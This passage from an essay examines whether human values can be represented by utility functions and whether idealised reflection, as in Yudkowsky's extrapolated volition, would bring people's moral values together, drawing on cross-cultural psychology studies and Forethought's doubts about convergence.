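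Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that people construct their preferences from reasons and from concepts such as cruelty or loyalty. Ben refuses prawns because he thinks the dish is cruel, and giving it a utility of −10 leaves out that reason. People may also be unable to compare some of their values. Suppose someone can't decide between a job near her ageing parents and a more interesting one abroad. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 a year for either job would settle it. It probably wouldn't, which suggests that she has no exact exchange rate between living near her parents and doing interesting work.

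Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate. This concerns how machines should behave, so one could accept it and still think that people have utility functions. Their criticism of the simple model is stronger on comparability than on reasons, because a utility function can't represent a person's inability to rank two options, but it can capture part of a person's reasons. Ben's fact-dependent utility, for example, specifies that his objection would disappear if prawns couldn't suffer.

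*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* is more optimistic about modelling what people want, but it argues that simple utility functions leave out why people value things. For example, Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want flu. If having flu is worth −10 to her, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 20 to 8 per cent, then being vaccinated is worth 0.12 × 10 = 1.2 to her. An observer who records only that she chose the vaccine may conclude that she enjoys being vaccinated. If he also records that she values the vaccine because it helps her avoid flu, he can infer that she will value other ways of avoiding it.

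We can infer what people want even if we have never observed them. The paper's example is Emmanuel Macron's cousin, who surely doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. We infer this from the cousin's probable interest in staying healthy. Such inferences undermine the picture of values as a list of separate items. However, the values of ideal Bayesian agents are connected in the same way, and the paper notes that Jeffrey's decision theory can represent this structure.

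The proposal works best for instrumental values. It doesn't explain how to infer what people value for its own sake, and it assumes that people are fairly good at connecting means with ends. Someone who fears scorpions but not cars, even though cars are far more likely to hurt her, would confuse an observer who relied on the proposal.

### What the defenders can say

Any possible behaviour perfectly maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. This defence of utility functions is correct but trivial, because such a function predicts nothing that we didn't put into it and makes mistakes impossible by definition. The second description of Fay, in which she wanted prawns whenever she was too tired to read past the first line of the menu, is an example.

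A better version describes the outcomes more carefully, as Savage did with the bathing suit. In the discussion under *Against utility functions*, which recommends dropping the concept from human ethics, one reader imagines a robot car built to drive as far as possible. It seeks fuel when its tank is empty and refuses it when the tank is full, and nobody would call that inconsistent. A harder case in the same discussion is a man who wants a relationship whenever he is single and wants to be single whenever he is in one. The reader suggests that he always wants both intimacy and freedom but notices only the one he lacks. If so, his values are stable, but he pursues them poorly.

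The reader would test this by talking to him. If he is content to go back and forth, that may be what he likes, but if he is unhappy about it, something has gone wrong. The same test applies to regret in Allais's problem. We can treat "nothing, after turning down a fortune" as a separate outcome, which makes choosing A and D consistent. This is a real explanation if the person independently says she cares about regret. If we add a new outcome whenever someone violates an axiom, we are only repeating the trivial defence.

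Defenders can also point out that a model need not be exact to be useful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves call rational choice theory "wildly successful" as a foundation for economics, and 92 per cent of the students in the experiment with small real prizes satisfied independence. These are good reasons to think the model can predict behaviour, but they are a weaker answer to the charge that it misleads us about values, because the observers of Greta and the violinist also predict most of what they see.

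The most useful defence of the model is that two sides in a dispute can state their probabilities and values separately, as Karnofsky suggests, even if neither resembles an ideal agent. Suppose a committee has to choose between the two disease programmes, and half its members have read about lives saved while the other half have read about deaths. They may well accuse each other of having the wrong priorities. If they write down every outcome of both programmes with its probability, many will find that they were reacting to different words. In DeKay's experiment, complete descriptions reduced the gap between the two groups from 24 percentage points to 10.

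This answers the charge, as long as nobody treats the numbers as a finished account of what they value. *Against utility functions* warns about people who think they know their own utility function and then say or do bizarre things because of it. Committee members who write down a utility may be forming it as they write, and preference reversals suggest that the result will depend on the question. The chairman may get one ranking by asking what each programme is worth in money and a different one by asking which programme the members prefer.

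## Whether reflection would bring human values together

The chairman may still hope that the members would settle on one ranking after enough thought. Some philosophers rely on the same hope when they define a person's values as what that person would want if they were better informed, more consistent or more reflective. A procedure that defines values this way is called an *idealisation*. If it works, it gives each person a utility function, even though their actual choices don't fit one. If it also gives everybody the same one, somebody is mistaken in many of the disputes that look like clashes of ultimate values.

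### Rescuing a confused value

Suppose people value warmth for its own sake, and want the world to be warm as well as to feel warm themselves. Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Nobody gets a cosy feeling from imagining particles bumping into one another, so some people conclude that heat is an illusion and that they have been caring about nothing.

In *Rescuing the utility function*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, Yudkowsky recommends a calmer response. If one thing turns out to consist of another, we should by default feel about the second as we felt about the first. Heat is still real even though it consists of moving particles, and anyone who preferred warm summers to cold winters before learning this can go on preferring them. Yudkowsky intends the advice for things people really do value, such as happiness, which may seem pointless to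 someone who has just learned that it consists of neurons firing.

The rescue is easy for heat because moving particles do everything that heat does, such as melting ice. It would be harder if people had also valued the "heat" of chili peppers and thought it was the same as a fire's heat. They would have to decide whether to value both separately or stop caring about one.

The entry describes three kinds of agent: one that is confused about warmth and knows it, one that has erased every feeling it had about warmth, and one that feels about moving particles as people used to feel about warmth. The last two are consistent and don't want to change, so the confused agent can't tell which to become merely by trying to be consistent. Yudkowsky concedes this, and says that an argument for rescuing warmth has to appeal to intuitions the confused agent already has, such as that it isn't very sensible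 to end up valuing nothing.

This is a large concession, because it means two people could start with the same confusion, learn the same physics, reason without error, and still end up with different utility functions, one giving up on warmth and the other keeping it. Yudkowsky can reply that almost everyone's intuitions favour keeping warmth, so whoever gave it up has ignored some of their own intuitions. That is plausible for warmth but less so for the chili peppers, where people may have no intuitions strong enough to decide the matter.

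Arbital applies the same advice to the utility function itself. Human preferences aren't coherent, but Yudkowsky thinks it's better to look for reasonably coherent preferences among them than to conclude that nobody really wants anything.

### Extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) had already proposed a way to look for them. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but in another sense he wants box B, since he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his *volition*.

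A person's *extrapolated volition* is what he would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more the person he wished he were. Thinking faster would help a man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would see a much simpler way if he thought for another week. Yudkowsky illustrates the wish to be a different person with Fred, who decides to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's extrapolated volition.

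Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong with an extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred might come to want any of several things. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't get one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. He would agree with a short-distance result as soon as he heard the explanation, but would find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

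So the definition doesn't guarantee a single answer for each person. If Fred came from a remote island and we asked him how to design an AI, he would need years of education before he could reply, and small accidents during those years would lead him to different designs. Yudkowsky wanted a powerful AI to act on humanity's extrapolated volition only where people's volitions were predictable and agreed with one another. He also wanted it to require more agreement for promoting something than for preventing it. He set a stricter limit between human beings. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should not claim to know what Fred wants better than Fred does.

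### Which procedure counts?

If a robot had "make paperclips" written into its program, we could read its goal and give it more knowledge without altering that goal. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that people's values aren't written down anywhere like this, so we can't check whether an idealisation has preserved them. We need some way to tell extrapolation from brainwashing, since both change a person's desires.

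Facts alone may not resolve a conflict between values, though giving people all the relevant facts seems the safest procedure. Suppose Hugo, the diner who assigns only −1.25 to eating prawns that suffer, thinks that boiling a dog alive for dinner would be monstrous, even if a prawn would suffer just as much. He also thinks that an animal's species makes no moral difference in itself. He has to give up at least one of these three views. Zoological facts won't determine whether he should come to care about prawns as he does about dogs, care about dogs as little as he does about prawns, or decide that species matters after all.

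The result may also depend on the order in which he considers the questions. Suppose he keeps whatever he has already endorsed and revises anything that conflicts with it. If he considers dogs and then the principle about species, he will change his mind about prawns. If he considers prawns and then the principle, he will change his mind about dogs. If he considers both animals first, he will reject the principle. In each case he ends up consistent, knows the same facts and has heard the same arguments.

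Letting Hugo decide how he should reflect may not settle the matter, because he may be as torn about that as he is about prawns, and he may favour a method he would reject if he understood where it led. Using the method he would choose after proper reflection would be circular. Nor is it enough that Hugo, having reflected, approves of the method he used, because a man brainwashed by a cult may approve just as strongly of what the cult did to him. Adding more thought, or a panel of advisers to check each step, doesn't solve the problem, because we would still need a way to judge the extra thought or the panel's advice.

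Carlsmith's other worry is that a version of Hugo who knew everything would be so unlike him that Hugo couldn't understand what it valued, let alone why. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, suggests that many people would find such a self alien and undesirable. Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values by choosing which of their possible selves to trust.

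These objections count strongly against the claim that idealisation yields one exact utility function for each person. But a person can still be mistaken, as Carlsmith allows, because different idealisation procedures can give many of the same answers. Whichever view Hugo gives up, he will still think it wrong to boil an animal alive for no reason, and doing so would be wrong by any standard he might reasonably adopt.

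### Reasons to expect convergence, and some doubts

Even if each person's values are somewhat indefinite, people might still end up with similar values. Yudkowsky expects this mainly because of how genes are inherited. A child's genes are a mixture of its parents', so any complex brain mechanism that needs many genes to work together has to be nearly universal in the species. Individuals can differ in how evolution has tuned the mechanism, but not much in its design. In the discussion under *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, he says that if humans fall into groups with different moral values, he would expect the groups to divide by age, sex or brain damage rather than as "Muslims vs. Christians". He means only the values that people would enforce on others, so a taste for pepperoni pizza doesn't count.

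The other reason is that many moral disputes rest on factual ones. Widows in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar may not eat fish, which Americans tend to regard as an arbitrary custom. People in the town believe that fish excites a woman's sexual appetite, and that a widow who eats it will act on her desires and offend her husband's spirit. Both groups presumably think it wrong to insult one's husband. Richard Boyd, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, thinks that agreement on non-moral issues "would eliminate almost all disagreement" about ordinary moral questions.

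Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay doubted that a shared design leads to shared values. One pointed out that people in different cultures rank the same values differently. For example, some would rather die with honour than live in disgrace, and others would not. Another reader expected such differences to disappear once people learned about the cultures they could have grown up in. A third replied that if the baby he once was had grown up in a radically different culture, the resulting adult would not have been him in any meaningful sense. If so, it is unclear why that adult's values should have any authority over his own.

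Small differences in tuning could also have large effects. One reader imagined two people whose valuations of a policy differ by a billionth of a life for each person affected. If the policy affects a billion people, the difference adds up to a whole life. Another reader cited sexual orientation, where people with much the same brain design want different things and none of them is misinformed or defective. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't count sexual orientation among the values people should enforce on one another. This deals with the example but narrows his claim to what people would require of everybody, and they might converge on that while still wanting very different lives.

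Yudkowsky's test involves offering a psychopath a pill that would make him care about others. Some readers reversed it. One, whose highest goal was his own happiness, considered a pill that would turn him into a psychopath. He accepted that he might be happier afterwards, but would refuse because the happy person wouldn't be him. A psychopath could refuse the original pill for the same reason. Another reader guessed that many people would take a pill that removed their concern for others, especially if somebody described it as a defence.

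The reader who had asked about a pill for caring less also raised a problem for people who would refuse to care either more or less about others. It would be a remarkable coincidence if they already cared exactly the right amount. A second reader admitted feeling that he did, but suspected that this was status quo bias. His suspicion makes sense if there is a right amount that he could have missed. But if his present feelings set the standard, he already cares the right amount, and by the same reasoning so does the psychopath.

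### How much disagreement do facts explain?

Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, tested whether people condemn only what they think is harmful. They interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and the Brazilian cities of Recife and Porto Alegre, in twelve groups of 30 that differed by city, age and social class. The adults heard five stories about offensive acts that hurt nobody. In one, a family cooks and eats its dog after a car has killed it. In another, a woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. In a third, a son breaks a promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every week.

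After each story the interviewers asked, among other things, whether the act hurt anyone and whether it would bother the person to see it. They also described two countries, one where people often do this and one where they never do, and asked whether both customs were all right. Anyone who said one country had a bad custom was treating the act as wrong everywhere. The table shows the average percentages for adults. The last column includes only answers from people who said the act hurt nobody but would bother them.

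| Adults | Saw some harm | Wrong everywhere | Wrong everywhere, if harmless but offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 40% | 70% | 76% |
| Recife, students | 41% | 26% | 33% |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 51% | 64% | 79% |
| Porto Alegre, students | 35% | 29% | 28% |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 34% | 63% | 60% |
| Philadelphia, students | 28% | 14% | 10% |

The groups did not differ significantly in how much harm they saw, so beliefs about harm can't explain why they judged so differently. Among the groups that condemned the acts, people's feelings predicted their judgements better than their beliefs about harm did. Social class made much more difference than nationality, as Haidt later stressed. The poorer Philadelphians answered more like poorer Brazilians than like students at the nearby university.

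The study is good evidence against the idea that all moral disagreement is about who gets hurt. It is weaker evidence about whether reflection would bring people's values together. The interviews with adults lasted about 25 minutes, and the groups differed in schooling and religion as well as in income. Someone who thinks that God forbids eating dogs holds a belief that might be false, and their answer to the question about harm would not reveal that belief.

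John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argue that some disagreements would survive even if people knew all the facts. Their best-known evidence comes from research by Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on honour in the American South. Nisbett and Cohen sent hundreds of employers a letter from an invented job applicant with a criminal conviction. In one version he had killed a man in a fight, after the man told a whole bar that he was sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. In the other he had stolen a car when his family needed money. Among the 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than northern ones, but the two groups were equally sympathetic to the thief. In a laboratory experiment, an assistant bumped into white male students and insulted them. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by roughly 85 per cent in the southerners and 35 per cent in the northerners. Without the insult,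 it rose by about 40 per cent in both groups.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Doris co-wrote, it is hard to imagine a fact that would settle this. Northerners and southerners presumably agree that the man in the bar provoked the applicant, but differ over what provocation justifies. Critics reply that the two groups may differ only in how strongly they disapprove of the killing or how readily they forgive it.

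Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, describes another study, based on unpublished data, that Doris and Plakias use. Chinese and American students read about a town where the authorities frame and punish an innocent man for a murder to prevent a riot that would kill many people. The American students tended to say that this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say that it was right and that the townspeople were responsible for the man's punishment. Yet the two groups gave similar answers when asked whether the man would suffer and whether the riot would have caused suffering. Fitzpatrick notes that both groups seem to value the man's liberty and the town's peace. If so, they differ over how much of one to give up for the other, much as Hugo and Ben differ over pleasure and suffering.

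Later studies have found more general differences. Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser reported in 2010 that rural Mayan people in Chiapas, Mexico, did not think causing harm was worse than letting the same harm happen. Urban Mayans nearby and Western internet users thought it was substantially worse. In 2016, H. Clark Barrett and colleagues compared eight small-scale societies with two Western ones. Whether a person intended an act greatly affected how people judged it in some of the ten societies, including both Western ones, but made little or no difference in others.

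Fitzpatrick does not think such findings rule out convergence. Most moral judgements are quick intuitions, and people absorb many of their norms from those around them without comparing them with their other principles. When psychologists ask why consensual incest between siblings is wrong, for example, people often insist that it is wrong but can't explain why. The disagreements might disappear if people examined their intuitions more carefully. This is a fair reply to Doris and Plakias, whose studies recorded what people think, not what they would think after years of reflection. But hardly anyone has reflected for that long, so the same reply could be used to explain away almost any disagreement. It would be more convincing if people who reflect more also agreed more.

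Moral philosophers reflect on these questions professionally and still disagree. Brian Leiter regards their disagreement as the best evidence against convergence, while Derek Parfit thought it was too early to judge because secular moral philosophy is so young. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral disagreement, revised in 2026, calls a dispute *radical* if it would persist even in the best conditions human inquirers could hope for. It concludes that confident estimates of how many disputes are radical seem premature, partly because philosophers disagree about what counts as a failure of reasoning. Some think emotion distorts reasoning, while others think it can help us see what matters.

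### Forethought's doubts about moral convergence

In an essay, Forethought considers what would happen if people had far more time and help to reflect, including advice from AI systems much wiser than any human. Forethought thinks it unlikely, even in reasonably good conditions, that most people with power would come to hold an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it.

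They think present agreement is weak evidence that reflection would bring people's values together. People with very different outlooks value health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants will both try to cure diseases first. Once they have the power to design lives in detail, the first may aim for something like undifferentiated bliss, which the second would consider nearly worthless. People also have reasons to conform to those around them. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president reported a revelation after heavy pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

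The essay also compares moral reflection to a walk. People who set out from the same spot are still close together after 10 metres, but may be far apart after 100 miles. If their directions differ by ten degrees, they will be less than two metres apart after 10 metres and more than 17 miles apart after 100 miles. The comparison explains why present agreement is weak evidence that people would agree after reflection, but it assumes that nothing draws the walkers back together. Walkers who start on opposite sides of a valley and always head downhill, for example, will meet at the bottom.

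Forethought's main argument is about whether any such valley exists. If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, people who reflect well are more likely to agree about them, but the truths may be so strange and demanding that people ignore them or avoid learning them. Someone who suspects that long reflection would stop him putting his partner's interests above a stranger's may still want to buy his partner a birthday present. If what is good depends instead on each person's idealised attitudes, people would find their own conclusions more motivating, but there would be little reason to expect different people to reach the same ones. Even two utilitarians who agreed that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on exactly what pleasure is, which of countless possible experiences are best, and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently.

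This argument is persuasive about whether people would agree closely enough to want nearly the same ideal future, but that is a very high standard. Forethought thinks that small differences could leave one side without most of what it values. Bob and Sally need to agree only about abortion. After enough thought, they could find that one of them had been wrong about it, even if they never agreed about the best possible experience.

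People whose values don't converge can still bargain instead of fighting, and Forethought thinks a very good future is more likely to come from such bargaining. For example, someone who hates litter can offer to recycle if a neighbour who cares about recycling stops littering, and both will think the world has improved.

### Mistakes or real differences

If two people who disagree would reach the same conclusion however they reflected, within reason, then at least one of them is now mistaken by his or her own standards. Their dispute is like that of Carol and Dan, who have each checked part of the same list. The conclusion might still not be true in some further sense, because all humans might share the same bias. But anyone who defines a person's values by idealisation has no further standard for judging the conclusion.

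If the two people would still disagree after reflection, the same definition implies that their values really do differ and that neither need be mistaken. Some moral realists, who believe in moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes, would resist this conclusion. Russ Shafer-Landau, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Psychology*, holds that disagreement doesn't threaten any kind of realism. *An Alternative to Relativism* defends a related view, *divergentism*, which allows for such deep disagreements without treating moral truth as relative. On such views, one of the two people may be wrong even though no argument would ever show it. This position is coherent, but it gives them no way to find out which of them is wrong.

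Many disputes probably fall between a mistake and a difference in values, because at least one person's values are not yet definite enough to make it either. For example, Ben objects much more strongly than Hugo to eating prawns that suffer. If Hugo would change his mind however he reflected, his present view is a mistake, and Ben can help him see it. If he would never change it, they have different values. But whether Hugo changes his mind depends on what he thinks about first. Ben could start with dogs, then ask whether species matters, and so persuade Hugo to care about prawns as much as he does. Someone else could start with prawns and, with equally good arguments, persuade Hugo to stop worrying about dogs.
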